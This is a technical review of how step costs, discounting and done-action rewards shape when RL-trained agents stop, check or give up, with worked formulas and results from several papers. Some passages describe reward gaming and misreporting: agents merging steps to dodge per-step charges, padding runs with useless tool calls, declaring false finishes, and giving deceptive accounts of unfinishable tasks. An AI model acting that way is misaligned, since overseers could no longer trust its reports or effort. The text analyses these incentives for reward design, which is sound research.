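Suppose success earns 1 and each step costs c. The agent's current result has a chance p of passing. The agent can stop now, or take one more step that raises the chance by g and then stop. The costs of earlier steps are the same either way, so they drop out:

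expected return from stopping = p

expected return from one more step = p + g − c

If success earns a reward of 1 and each step carries a penalty of c, taking another step raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than c. A plan of k steps must increase that chance by more than k × c. When c is 0.01, the penalty for 100 steps equals the reward for solving one task.

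If the agent knows that its result is correct, g is 0 and it should stop at once. If it is unsure, the step cost limits how long it should keep checking. For the agent in the earlier example, which was 95% sure of its result, the first check gained 0.0075, the second 0.0053 and each later one less. If each check takes one step, six checks are worth making at a step cost of 0.001, two at 0.005 and none at 0.01.

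A high step cost also discourages necessary work. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a 12-step repair would raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%. The repair would then add 0.40 to the expected reward. At 0.01 per step, the 12 steps subtract 0.12, so the agent should make the repair. At 0.05 per step, they subtract 0.60, so the agent does better by submitting the patch it has.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) points out that a penalty on the number of rounds discourages all steps equally, useful or not. The edit that solves the task and the tenth rerun of a test receive the same penalty, so the reward distinguishes them only by their effect on success. A penalty that starts after the first success would avoid discouraging the search for a solution, but the trainer would need to know when that success occurred.

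### Discounting as a time cost

A discount factor γ below 1 scales down the final reward instead of subtracting from it. After k extra turns, a reward of 1 is worth γᵏ. After 16 extra turns, 85% of the reward remains if γ is 0.99, and 44% if γ is 0.95.

One more step now pays if γ × (p + g) is greater than p, which means

g > p × (1 − γ) / γ

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is 95% sure of its result needs another step to raise its probability of success by more than 0.0096 to justify taking it. For an agent that is 20% sure, the threshold is 0.002. Discounting therefore penalises delay most when the agent is likely to succeed, and an agent with no chance of success loses nothing by continuing.

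The effect of discounting also depends on what counts as a time step. Chen, Yang and colleagues discount future reward by a factor of 0.95 per turn in VETTA, but not per token. An extra turn therefore reduces the value of the remaining reward by 5%, while writing a longer message within the same turn has no effect on it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a research agent whose training applies the discount only to correct runs. If a run has T steps and earns an outcome reward r, the reward for step i is

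r × γ^(T − i)

The last step of any correct run gets the full reward r, and earlier steps get less the further they are from the end. With r at 1 and an illustrative discount factor γ of 0.95, the first step gets 0.63 in a correct 10-step run and 0.28 in a correct 26-step run.

Once the task is solved, this rule gives submitting a reward of 1. If the agent checks its work again before submitting, the check gets only 0.95. Moonshot AI trains mainly with REINFORCE, a basic method that changes the probability of each action in proportion to its reward. The update therefore favours submitting over checking again, even if the agent never fails the task.

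### When giving up pays

A discount never makes quitting better than trying, because a failed run earns 0 however long it lasts. A step cost can, if the trainer also charges it to failed runs. Suppose a task needs 40 more steps at 0.01 each, and quitting immediately scores 0. If q is the chance of success, then

expected return from trying = q − 0.40

Quitting is better when q is below 40%. The threshold falls if successful attempts finish early. For example, if successes take 20 steps and failures take all 40, quitting is better only when q is below one third.

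This matters most at the start of training, when success rates are low. Under the 40-step charge, an agent with a 25% chance of solving a task would earn an average of −0.15 by trying. Training would push it towards quitting, even though practice might have raised its success rate. If it learns to quit immediately on every attempt, all the runs in a group earn the same reward, and GRPO provides no signal to start trying again.

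The length penalty that Golubev and colleagues used also applies to failed runs. With their limit of 40 turns, an agent at turn 10 that expects to finish at turn 25 faces a penalty of 0.5, so it gets a higher expected reward by submitting a wrong patch immediately unless its chance of success exceeds 50%. After they doubled the limit, the penalty for the same plan fell to 0.21. A length penalty that applies regardless of outcome discourages loops, but it also discourages long attempts at hard tasks.

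### Conditions, allowances and caps

Designers can weaken the incentive to quit in several ways. The table applies each one to the 40-step task. Its last column gives the extra return an agent gets for submitting a correct result at step 25 instead of step 40.

| Charge | Quitting beats trying if the chance of success is | Gain from submitting at step 25 instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per step in every run | below 40% | 0.15 |
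| The same, with the first 20 steps free | below 20% | 0.15 |
| The same from the first step, capped at 0.10 | below 10% | 0 |
| 0.01 per step in successful runs only | never | 0.15 |
| No step cost, discount factor of 0.99 | never | 0.11 |

Applying step penalties only to successful runs removes the incentive to quit, as long as the total penalty stays below 1. This works much like discounting, which also reduces the reward only when the agent succeeds. But a failed run of 40 steps then scores the same as a failed run of five, so the agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless task or break out of a loop.

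*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, combines this condition with a free allowance. If a successful run contains n tokens written by the model and the allowance is N, the reward is

1, if n is at most N

1 − α × ln(n / N), if n is greater than N

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from N to 2N tokens costs as much as going from 2N to 4N. *FrogNano* reports that the penalty kept the average number of tokens under control throughout training.

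The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, uses another penalty that rises more slowly as a run gets longer. Its input x is a weighted sum of several kinds of tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k × (1 − q))

Here k and q set the curvature. With k at 1 and q at 0.5 (illustrative values), the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, as do the next five and the next seven. The penalty is meant to make the model quick on easy requests and let it take longer on hard ones. But a check adds much less to the penalty after a long search than after a short one, so in the longest runs the penalty does the least to discourage the model from continuing after it has succeeded.

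A cap can keep a penalty from outweighing success. *MemComposer* (2026) trains a model to choose which stored memories to give an agent, and penalises selections that exceed a set size. The trainer tests each selection in eight trials, so one more success raises the reward by 1/8, or 0.125. The penalty never exceeds 0.1, so a selection can't outscore one with more successes just by being smaller. A step penalty capped in the same way couldn't outweigh an additional success either, but once a run reached the cap, further steps would add no penalty.

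### RetroAgent's penalty

Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, combine a condition, an allowance and a cap. Their agent plans how to make a target molecule by working backwards to ingredients that are for sale. It repeatedly calls a chemistry model that proposes reactions for one molecule, then chooses which reactions to pursue. If N is the number of those calls, the penalty is

min(0.3, 0.02 × max(0, N − 20))

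A second penalty of the same form applies to the depth of the route, and the first 20 reaction steps are not penalised. The agent receives 1 minus both penalties for a complete route and −1 for an incomplete one, with further deductions for malformed tool calls. For a complete, shallow route, it receives 1.00 if it makes 20 calls, 0.90 if it makes 25, and 0.70 if it makes 35 or more.

Even at both caps, a completed route scores 0.4, well above the −1 for failure, so finishing scores better than quitting. Scoring failure at −1 instead of 0 also weakens the effect of the charge. The gap between full success and failure is 2 points instead of 1, so a charge of 0.02 has about the same influence as 0.01 would with a 0/1 reward.

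The environment ends the episode as soon as the route is complete, so the penalties affect only how the agent searches. During training, the average run grew from about 12 turns to 27, while the success rate on training targets rose from about 30% to 90%.

The allowance of unpenalised calls may explain why the penalty on calls didn't prevent this growth. In two solved examples from Zhu and colleagues, the agent made four calls in 11 turns and five calls in 14. At that rate, an average run of 27 turns would include about ten calls and incur no penalty, and a run would hit the 90-turn limit before it reached the cap.

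The table shows the success rate on 190 test targets after a single attempt and after repeated attempts with a total budget of 200 calls.

| Penalties in training | Single attempt | Budget of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and depth | 53.3% | 78.6% |
| Calls only | 51.2% | 73.8% |
| Depth only | 50.8% | 74.1% |
| Calls and depth, both doubled | 48.3% | 75.6% |

Zhu and colleagues interpret the last row as trading first-attempt success for efficiency. The evidence for that trade is weak, because the agent with doubled penalties also solved fewer targets than the standard agent at budgets of 50 and 100 calls. The comparison includes no agent trained without either penalty, so it doesn't establish whether the penalties help.

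### What group scoring does to a charge

These calculations give the reward, but GRPO trains on how a run's reward compares with others in its group, so a deduction has no effect if it is the same for every member. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. At each point in a team discussion, they sample 16 candidate messages and deduct 0.05 from each for taking a speaking turn. Subtracting the group's average removes the deduction, so, as they note, it discourages neither speaking nor long messages.

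Whole runs usually differ in length, so a step cost survives this subtraction. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes its size. The change is greatest in groups where every run succeeds, which have no effect on the policy under 0/1 rewards. Adding a step cost brings such groups back into training. If run i takes Lᵢ steps, its reward is 1 − c × Lᵢ, and its advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (mean length − Lᵢ) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

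The step cost c cancels out of GRPO's advantages when every run in a group succeeds. Suppose seven successful runs take 20 steps and an eighth takes 21. The longer run gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether c is 0.01 or 0.0001. A group where seven runs succeed and one fails would get the same advantages, so GRPO penalises the extra step as heavily as failing the task.

The size of c still matters in a group with both successes and failures. The next table compares two groups of eight runs. Half of the successful runs take 20 steps and half take 40, and failed runs score 0 with no step cost subtracted.

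| Group | c = 0.001: short success, long success | c = 0.01: short success, long success |
|---|---|---|
| Four succeed, four fail | +1.02, +0.98 | +1.26, +0.70 |
| All eight succeed | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 |

When the step cost c is 0.001, the gap between short and long successes is about 0.04 in the mixed group and 2 in the all-success group. The pressure to be brief therefore rises sharply as the agent masters a task, even though the step cost stays the same.

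This can train an agent to skip checks that the break-even rule favours. Suppose four of eight runs make a one-step check that raises the chance of success from 95% to 95.75%, a gain 75 times the step cost c of 0.0001. In the roughly 68% of groups where all eight runs succeed, the runs that checked get −1 and the others get +1. Averaged over all groups, this gap favours skipping the check by about 1.4, whereas the groups with failures favour making it by only about 0.02.

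*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses the same amplification in a recommender system, where the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. When the rewards in a group differ by only one vote out of 40, their standard deviation is tiny, so that one-vote difference can carry as much weight as a difference of 40 votes. Training this way diverged for one model but succeeded for another that had a control on length, so the amplification doesn't always cause visible trouble.

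Correct runs can also get negative advantages when a few runs fail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) explains that this may be unavoidable when, say, 15 of 16 responses are correct, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. It recommends a penalty weak enough that a correct response of average length keeps a non-negative advantage. This rule cannot always hold when every response is correct, because shorter responses can get a positive advantage only if longer ones get a negative one.

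Trainers can restore the meaning of c by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example with the one-step check, the average advantage would then favour checking by 0.0074, the gain minus the cost. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also tests dividing by the standard deviation across the whole batch, which keeps a small difference within one group small.

*FrogNano* instead discards groups whose raw task rewards are all equal, and only then applies the length penalty. This prevents tiny differences in length from dominating, but it also removes any pressure to stop sooner on tasks the agent always solves.

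RetroAgent's allowance offers partial protection, because runs with up to 20 calls earn the same reward if they are otherwise equal. But Zhu and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation, so if seven runs finish within the allowance and one uses 21 calls, that run's score of 0.98 becomes −2.65. Doubling the penalties has almost no effect in groups where every run completes its route. The lower success rate with doubled penalties probably therefore came from groups with some failures, or from chance.

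### How agents avoid the charge

A step cost applies to whatever the trainer counts as a step, so an agent can reduce its total penalty by doing more work in each step. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Token Length*, where they used the Step Pruner method to train models to solve mathematics problems in a single answer. They counted each paragraph as a step and deducted 0.01 from a correct answer's reward for each paragraph beyond the number in the shortest correct answer to the same problem.

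During training, the models first shortened their answers by dropping redundant steps. Later they merged several steps into one paragraph, so the number of paragraphs kept falling while the total length levelled off. Wu and colleagues therefore stop training when answers no longer get shorter. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, training cut their 7-billion-parameter model's average answer from 4,053 to 1,353 tokens, and accuracy barely changed (91.8% before, 92.0% after). The trained model also spent a smaller share of its sentences on verification and self-correction.

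A larger charge made the evasion worse. At 0.1 per paragraph, the model began merging steps early, and its final answers were longer than with smaller charges. Charges from 0.01 down to 0.0001 led to answers of similar length. Group scoring would be expected to produce this similarity when most answers to a problem are correct, but Wu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Penalising tokens instead of paragraphs removes the incentive to merge paragraphs, but it reduced the average answer on MATH500 to 598 tokens and accuracy to 64.2%. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with ShorterBetter, an earlier method that penalises tokens. After 600 training steps, the model had stopped writing any reasoning before its answer.

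An agent with tools can merge steps by putting several commands in one turn. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says a length penalty taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. This can remove unnecessary turns, because independent files don't need separate ones. But if an agent runs a test and submits in the same turn, it cannot act on the test result. A per-turn penalty would still favour merging the two steps, even though doing so makes the test useless.

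*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains coding agents with a penalty on long messages within each turn, up to 0.5 for a message of more than 2,048 tokens. An agent could reduce this penalty by spreading the same text over more turns, whereas a step cost encourages it to take fewer. The trainer exempts the last turn it uses in the update, so a long final message is not penalised.

### When extra turns come from lost memory

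Length penalties assume that the agent could have done the same work in fewer steps. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which that assumption failed. The agent, a 122-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks, summarises its history when it becomes too long and continues from the summary. In this run, 98.3% of full summaries failed because the requested length did not match the space available, which left the agent with a short fragment of its history.

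The agent then repeated work it had already completed. The average run length rose from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs reached their time limit. Yang and colleagues warn that a length penalty would not fix the memory failure.

The break-even rule shows what such a penalty would do instead. Suppose an agent has tested its patch and is 95% sure it is correct, but then loses the record of the test and is only 60% sure. If the chances of finding and fixing a fault are unchanged, the gain from another check seems to rise from 0.0075 to 0.06. At a cost of 0.01, the agent is right to repeat the test, given what it remembers. A cost above 0.06 would stop the repetition, but it would also make the agent submit untested patches that it was only 60% sure of.

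Runs can also become longer because the agent is doing more useful work. Yang and colleagues used no length penalty in their main training run and gave a reward of 0.05 for each check that passed. The average run grew from 10.4 to about 20.7 turns and then levelled off, while the success rate on 89 held-out terminal tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier experiment with an additive length penalty, runs grew past 50 turns without levelling off, so a length penalty doesn't guarantee shorter runs.

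The final agent still wasted effort on some tasks. It failed to solve six of them, timing out after 164 to 473 turns, compared with 6 to 40 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models ran with different token limits and reasoning settings. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent retains after each summary, and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost, before changing the reward.

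## What does an explicit done action add, and how can it be scored?

A per-step penalty gives an agent a reason to stop, but the agent can respond only if it can end the episode. The policy assigns a probability to a done action such as `submit` on every turn, as it does for any other action. Training can raise that probability in solved states and lower it in unsolved ones.

The done action also makes false finishes and missed finishes possible.

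### Four outcomes and a threshold

The value of finishing depends on the rewards for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Goal reached | Agent issued the done action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finish | Yes | Yes | C |
| False finish | No | Yes | F |
| Missed finish | Yes | No | M |
| Budget exhausted without success | No | No | B |

Let p be the chance that the current state is correct, and suppose that further turns would not change it. Then

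expected return from finishing now = p × C + (1 − p) × F

expected return from never finishing = p × M + (1 − p) × B

If the result is right, finishing gains C − M. If it is wrong, finishing loses B − F. When both differences are positive, finishing now is better if

p > (B − F) / ((C − M) + (B − F))

Suppose a correct finish earns 1, a false finish earns −0.5 and the other two outcomes earn 0. The agent should then declare the task done only if its chance of being correct is above 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. Without the penalty, this threshold is 0, so the agent should submit anything that has a chance of passing. GRPO keeps the same threshold as long as cut-off runs stay in the update.

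A threshold helps only if the agent's confidence reflects its real chance of being right. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) tests this with a trained model that can attempt a task or abstain. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the model failed 86% of the tasks it would otherwise have skipped, compared with 58% of all validation tasks. The result shows that a trained model can decline selectively, although abstaining differs from judging whether a long piece of work is complete.

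### Finishing now or checking first

Never finishing is an easy alternative to beat. An agent with a promising result usually has a better option, which is to check once more and then finish. With d and r again as the chances of finding and repairing a fault, each repair turns a false finish into a correct one and adds C − F:

gain from one more check = (1 − p) × d × r × (C − F)

With a step cost of c, and assuming that the check does no harm, finishing now is better if

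p > 1 − c / (d × r × (C − F))

The table uses the earlier 30% chance of finding a fault and 50% chance of repairing it, with C = 1 and M = B = 0.

| Reward for a false finish | Finishing beats never finishing above | Finishing beats one more check above (c = 0.01) | Finishing beats one more check above (c = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| −1 | 50% | 96.7% | 99.7% |

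A penalty for false finishes therefore also makes another check more valuable to an agent that is already fairly sure of its result. Even if steps carry no penalty, the risk of being cut off before submitting can outweigh that value. For an agent that is 95% sure and earns 0 for a false finish, another check is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.8 percentage points to that risk. If a false finish earns −1, the limit rises to about 1.6 points.

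### Which error each scheme encourages

The next table applies the threshold to four ways of scoring the done action.

| Scheme | C | F | M | B | Finishing beats never finishing if p is | Error it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the final state, declared or not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no difference | Missed finishes |
| Give credit only after a done action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0 | False finishes |
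| Give half credit to a correct result at the limit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | above 0 | False finishes |
| Give credit only after a done action and penalise false finishes | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | above 33% | Missed finishes on doubtful results, and extra checking |

The first scheme, which fits Su and colleagues' description of AppWorld, permits missed finishes without actively favouring them. *SWE-Master* uses the third.

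An environment can also check the content of the agent's report, as VIGIL does when it compares the agent's claim with the state of the house. Suppose the agent can report either success or failure, and an accurate report of failure earns h. If a false claim of success and a mistaken report of failure both earn 0, claiming success is better when p is above h / (1 + h). With h at 0.2, the threshold is 17%, so an agent whose chance of success is below that has a reason to report failure, even without a penalty for false finishes.

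A high h gives the agent less reason to attempt the task. If the agent can tell whether it has succeeded, trying before it reports raises its expected reward by s × (1 − h), where s is its chance of success. For a task with a 15% chance, that gain is 0.12 if h is 0.2 but only 0.03 if h is 0.8. If the attempt takes ten steps with a penalty of 0.01 each, the total penalty of 0.1 exceeds the gain in the second case.

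### Laguna's chain of checks

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit only after a done action and adds several small penalties. Poolside, an AI company, trained the two Laguna models on code repositories, command-line tasks and mathematics problems that require a code tool. When a run ends, software applies these checks in order, and the first one that fails determines the reward:

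1. **Format.** A malformed tool call or a violation of the chat format earns −0.1. Poolside applies this penalty only to the last turn.
2. **Minimum number of tool calls.** An agent that exits before making n_min calls earns −0.1.
3. **Limits.** A run that reaches its time or step limit earns 0.
4. **Task test.** A result that passes earns 1, and one that fails earns 0. For repository tasks, the test is the project's own test suite.

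Poolside also lists a penalty of −0.05 for a tool call that causes an execution error. It applies to the tokens of that step, whatever happens in the rest of the run.

Once the agent has made n_min calls, the four outcomes have the values in the second row of the previous table. A correct patch earns nothing if the run hits a limit before the agent submits it, while a wrong submission scores no lower than running out of time. The agent should therefore submit any patch that might pass.

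Before n_min calls, this preference reverses. Submitting earns −0.1 even if the patch is correct, because the early-exit check sets the reward before the task test applies, while continuing to the limit earns 0.

Poolside tuned n_min to suppress runs that "give up" before verifying the solution. A plain 0/1 reward adds no penalty for giving up, because quitting after two calls earns the same 0 as failing after 80 careful ones. Poolside also samples tasks more often if the starting model solved them less often, so groups in which every run fails are probably common early in training.

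The penalty gives such groups a training signal. Poolside calculates each run's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other runs in its group, weighted by token count. Suppose four runs all fail, with one quitting after 500 tokens and the other three writing 10,000 each. Every advantage would be 0 without the penalty, but with it the run that quit gets −0.1 and the others get about +0.002 each.

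### Tasks that need little work

The same penalty can punish an efficient solution. Suppose, for illustration, that n_min is 10 and a bug needs one search, one edit and one test run. An agent that submits a correct patch after those three calls earns −0.1, but it earns 1 if it makes seven more calls first. That difference of 1.1 is larger than the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect patch.

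The rule counts calls regardless of what they do, so seven harmless file reads satisfy it just as seven useful tests would. An agent that has given up can raise its reward from −0.1 to 0 by making the missing calls before it exits.

How often this matters depends on how n_min compares with the work the tasks require. Poolside drops tasks that the starting model always solved, which probably removes many of the shortest ones.

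Laguna-XS.2 had the longest delays in Cim and colleagues' measurements, but the minimum number of calls, n_min, is a doubtful explanation. The model's median first correct patch on SWE-bench Verified came only at step 38, so unless n_min was unusually high, the agent had already met the minimum by the time it solved the task. The penalty for making too few calls might still have taught the model a general habit of making more. The delays could also have arisen because the reward didn't penalise extra successful calls. Both explanations are conjecture, because Poolside's account of the reward includes no comparison without the penalty for too few calls.

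Designers can discourage agents from stopping without changing anything, and they don't need to count calls to do it. When Poolside turns past code changes into tasks, it removes any task whose tests an empty solution would pass, so an agent that submits immediately cannot earn a reward of 1. In *Anchor* (2026), some tasks give a reward of 0 if the agent leaves every relevant record unchanged. This rule doesn't penalise a short correct run, and an agent can't satisfy it just by reading files.

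Even without a special rule, an outcome reward can also make an agent give up less often. After Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained an AppWorld agent on such a reward, it gave up on failed calls to the apps about a third as often as before. This measures abandoning part of a task, not ending the episode.

Rewarding tool calls directly creates the opposite problem. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter agent on office workflows. Before training, one of the agent's two main failures was stopping after only reading information. For one type of task, the reward is 0.25 per tool call up to a total of 1, with no deduction for excess calls. Any four calls earn the full reward, so it is weak evidence that the agent finished the work.

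### When software can refuse the done action

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a check between its done action and the end of the run. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests one such check, called *evidence-carrying termination*, on synthetic data tasks. The agent must attach a certificate to its answer that links each claim to a recorded tool output. A program then checks that the evidence covers the right items and dates, repeats any calculation, and tells the agent to continue if something is missing or wrong.

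Liu compared evidence-carrying termination with a controller modelled on an existing system. When runs started from incomplete work, the controller ended 40 of 66 without adequate support, while evidence-carrying termination ended none without it. Across complete and incomplete starting points, the number of properly supported completions was similar, at 97 of 132 with the certificate and 92 of 132 with the controller. The certificate added an average of 0.90 turns and 4,653 tokens per run.

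A less exact check can also refuse good work. A language model that reviewed the full record kept 21 of 66 runs going when their work was complete, and it still allowed 18 of the 66 premature endings. Even the certificate shows only that an answer follows from the recorded evidence. If a tool returned false data or the list of requirements was incomplete, the program could approve a wrong answer.

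These results show that the whole system made better stopping decisions, but the model's tendency to finish early did not change, because the check did not train it. Such a check also cannot help when the agent keeps going after the task is done, because it only judges stops that the agent proposes.

Using such a check during training could reduce the agent's incentive to check its own work. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its patch. Given the earlier chances of finding and repairing a fault, its own check raises the expected reward to 0.66. If a perfect external check refuses every wrong patch without a penalty, and the agent then repairs half of them, submitting immediately has an expected reward of 0.80. Training would favour submitting early and relying on the external check to find faults. Penalising refused submissions would restore some of the incentive to check first.

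### Reporting that a task is impossible

Some tasks cannot be completed, for example because a necessary tool is missing. If honestly reporting this and running out of budget both earn 0, the agent has no reason to prefer the report. It can expect a higher reward from continuing if the task might still be possible, or from falsely claiming success if a faulty test might accept the claim.

Under Laguna's reward, an honest stop before n_min calls scores −0.1, which is worse than using the whole budget. Poolside avoids most such cases in training by dropping tasks that the starting model never solved. But the agent then gets little practice with tasks it should give up on.

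*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) created impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, but the models still continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues note that current evaluations mainly reward persistence, but they did not vary the training reward, so their results cannot show that it caused the models to continue.

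According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on some tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. For instance, some coding tasks lacked network or hardware access, and some browsing tasks had tools that were disabled or returned errors.

The resulting model gave deceptive responses in 17% of cases in a coding evaluation, compared with 47% for OpenAI's earlier o3. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The evaluations also measured whether the model was honest about its work, not how soon it stopped.

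GPT-5 did much worse when the instruction itself was faulty. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) showed models an app screen and asked for the next action. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to click a delete button to save a file, and others did not match the screen. GPT-5 correctly terminated on 4.4% of the self-contradictory instructions and 1.1% of the mismatched ones. Prompting it to check feasibility before acting raised these figures to 50.6% and 48.4%, while its success on feasible instructions stayed at 76.2%. The model could therefore recognise many of these conflicts but usually did not terminate unless prompted to check for them.

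Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible could encourage it to stop too soon on other tasks. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained a customer-service agent in episodes where tools failed, including some where the environment blocked every route to the goal. For this reason, they gave no reward for correctly stopping in the blocked episodes. An unsuccessful run earned partial credit for the required actions the agent had taken, but lost all of it after four identical calls. This scoring discouraged repetition but did not favour an honest stop over trying something different.

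The risk depends on how hard the possible tasks are. Let u be the chance that a task is impossible, s the chance of solving it if it is possible, h the reward for a correct report and g the penalty for a mistaken one. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, reporting is better than trying when

u > (s + g) / (s + g + h)

| Reward for a correct report | Penalty for a mistaken report | Report if u is above, when s is 50% | Report if u is above, when s is 5% |
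|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0.2 | 0 | 71% | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 51% |

If an agent gets full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and no penalty for a mistaken report, it should abandon a very hard task when it is only 5% sure that the task is impossible. A penalty for mistaken reports raises that threshold to 51%.

To apply such rewards, the environment has to distinguish an impossible task from one the agent failed. OpenAI could do this because it had created the obstacles itself. For tasks without a known answer, *SeekJudge* (2026) asks a language model to score whether the goal is inherently impossible, and instructs it not to count the agent's own mistakes as evidence. If that judgement is wrong, the reward could teach an agent to present its failure as an impossible task.

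## What happened when one training run charged for work after success?

*CaPtain* describes a training run that penalised an agent only for work it did after success and gave it a higher reward for declaring the task finished. Late in training, the agent nevertheless left about a third of its solved tasks undeclared.

The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that reads text and images. It controls a simulated robot arm by writing Python code, and it ends an episode by calling `finish()`. Each turn, which the paper calls a request, can contain several commands. Some commands take or measure camera images, and others, called physical actions, move the arm or gripper. An episode can last up to 60 requests and 18 minutes.

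The researchers first trained the model to imitate example runs, most of which came from GPT-6 Astra. They then used reinforcement learning on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks. In one successful run, the agent had to put a black bowl on a plate. At request 11 it opened the gripper over the plate, raised the arm and waited for a second. It then measured the bowl's position in a new image and called `finish()` at request 14.

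### The returns and the charge

The return depends on the final state and on whether the agent declared it finished:

| How the episode ends | Return |
|---|---|
| Goal met, agent calls `finish()` | 1 |
| Goal met, agent never calls `finish()` | 0.25 |
| Other failure | 0 |
| Goal not met, budget exhausted | −0.1 |
| Goal not met, agent calls `finish()` | −0.3 |

After the simulator first detects that the goal is met, the environment applies a penalty of 0.008 for each physical action and 0.005 for each request, up to a total of 0.45. If the goal then stays met for 15 requests in a row without a `finish()` call, the environment ends the episode and scores it as a missed finish.

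The penalty for the bowl task is small. If the simulator judged the task solved when the gripper opened, the two later physical actions reduce the return by 0.016 and the three later requests reduce it by 0.015, leaving about 0.97.

Two other penalties apply throughout the episode. The agent loses 0.02 for each failed or rejected physical action, and 0.008 for each action beyond 1.5 times the usual number for the task. The researchers added action penalties because reinforcement learning had taught the agent to pack more movements into each request. The average rose from 0.69 to 1.05 movements per request when the agent succeeded, and from 0.78 to 1.39 when it failed. The limit on requests did not prevent this. Camera measurements do not incur these penalties, so an agent that puts five checks into one request after success still loses only 0.005.

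### Finishing now or measuring again

Leave the charges aside and suppose that an agent in an unsolved scene would exhaust its budget if it never called `finish()`. By the earlier threshold formula, finishing now beats never finishing if the chance p that the goal is met satisfies

p > 0.2 / (0.75 + 0.2) ≈ 21%

Here the agent gains 0.75 by declaring a solved task finished, and loses 0.2 by declaring an unsolved task finished instead of running out of budget.

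The closer comparison is with measuring once more before finishing. A correct finish is worth 1.3 points more than a false one. With the earlier 30% chance of finding a fault and 50% chance of repairing it, one more check adds

gain = (1 − p) × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.195 × (1 − p)

A check that takes one request incurs a penalty of 0.005, but only if the task is already solved. If the probability of that is p, the average penalty is 0.005 × p.

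| Chance that the goal is met | Gain from one more check | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 95% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 97.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.005 |

With this charge, finishing is therefore the better choice only when the agent is more than 97.5% confident that it has already succeeded. An agent that starts at 95% reaches that level after two independent checks that find no errors. For finishing to be the better choice at 90%, the charge per request would have to be more than four times as high.

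An agent gains nothing by measuring until the environment ends the episode. If it makes 15 measurement requests and never calls `finish()`, it receives 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175, whereas finishing after ten would have given it about 0.95. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to finish at some point but a weak one to finish soon.

### Results at the chosen checkpoint

In an earlier run without the charge, missed finishes rose to about 20% per round of training. The researchers added the charge in response and describe it as a partial fix.

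The table shows the main run's results over the course of training, on 240 test episodes with starting positions that the researchers kept out of training. Each training round contains 256 episodes, and the trainer updates the model every four rounds. The researchers chose the version from round 300, after 75 updates, as their final agent.

| Episodes out of 240 | Before reinforcement learning | Round 128 | Round 292 | Round 300 |
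|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal met at the end | 133 | 174 | 177 | 177 |
| Goal met, with `finish()` | 125 | 159 | 156 | 162 |
| Missed finish | 8 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| False finish | 17 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

After reinforcement learning, the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task and called `finish()` rose from 52.1% to 67.5%. The share in which it called `finish()` without completing the task fell from 7.1% to 2.1%. Its claims to have finished were therefore right 97% of the time, up from 88%. Better checking could explain this, but so could greater skill at the tasks, since an agent that solves more of them has fewer chances to make a false claim.

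Missed finishes, by contrast, rose from 8 to 15, or from 6.0% to 8.5% of the episodes in which the agent met the goal. The rise may be partly chance, because the counts are small and rounds 292 and 300, only two updates apart, differ by six missed finishes.

The average episode fell from 39.1 to 32.6 requests over the same period, but this drop alone doesn't show that the agent got better at stopping. At round 300, all 73 episodes without a `finish()` call used the full 60 requests, and in 15 of them the agent had already met the goal.

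An 8.5% rate of missed finishes is not unusual for this kind of work. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 25 simulated robot tasks that they also had to solve by writing code, with no training for those tasks. Claude Opus 5, run through Claude Code, hit a limit before declaring success in three of its 34 successful attempts. GPT-6 Astra declared success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts.

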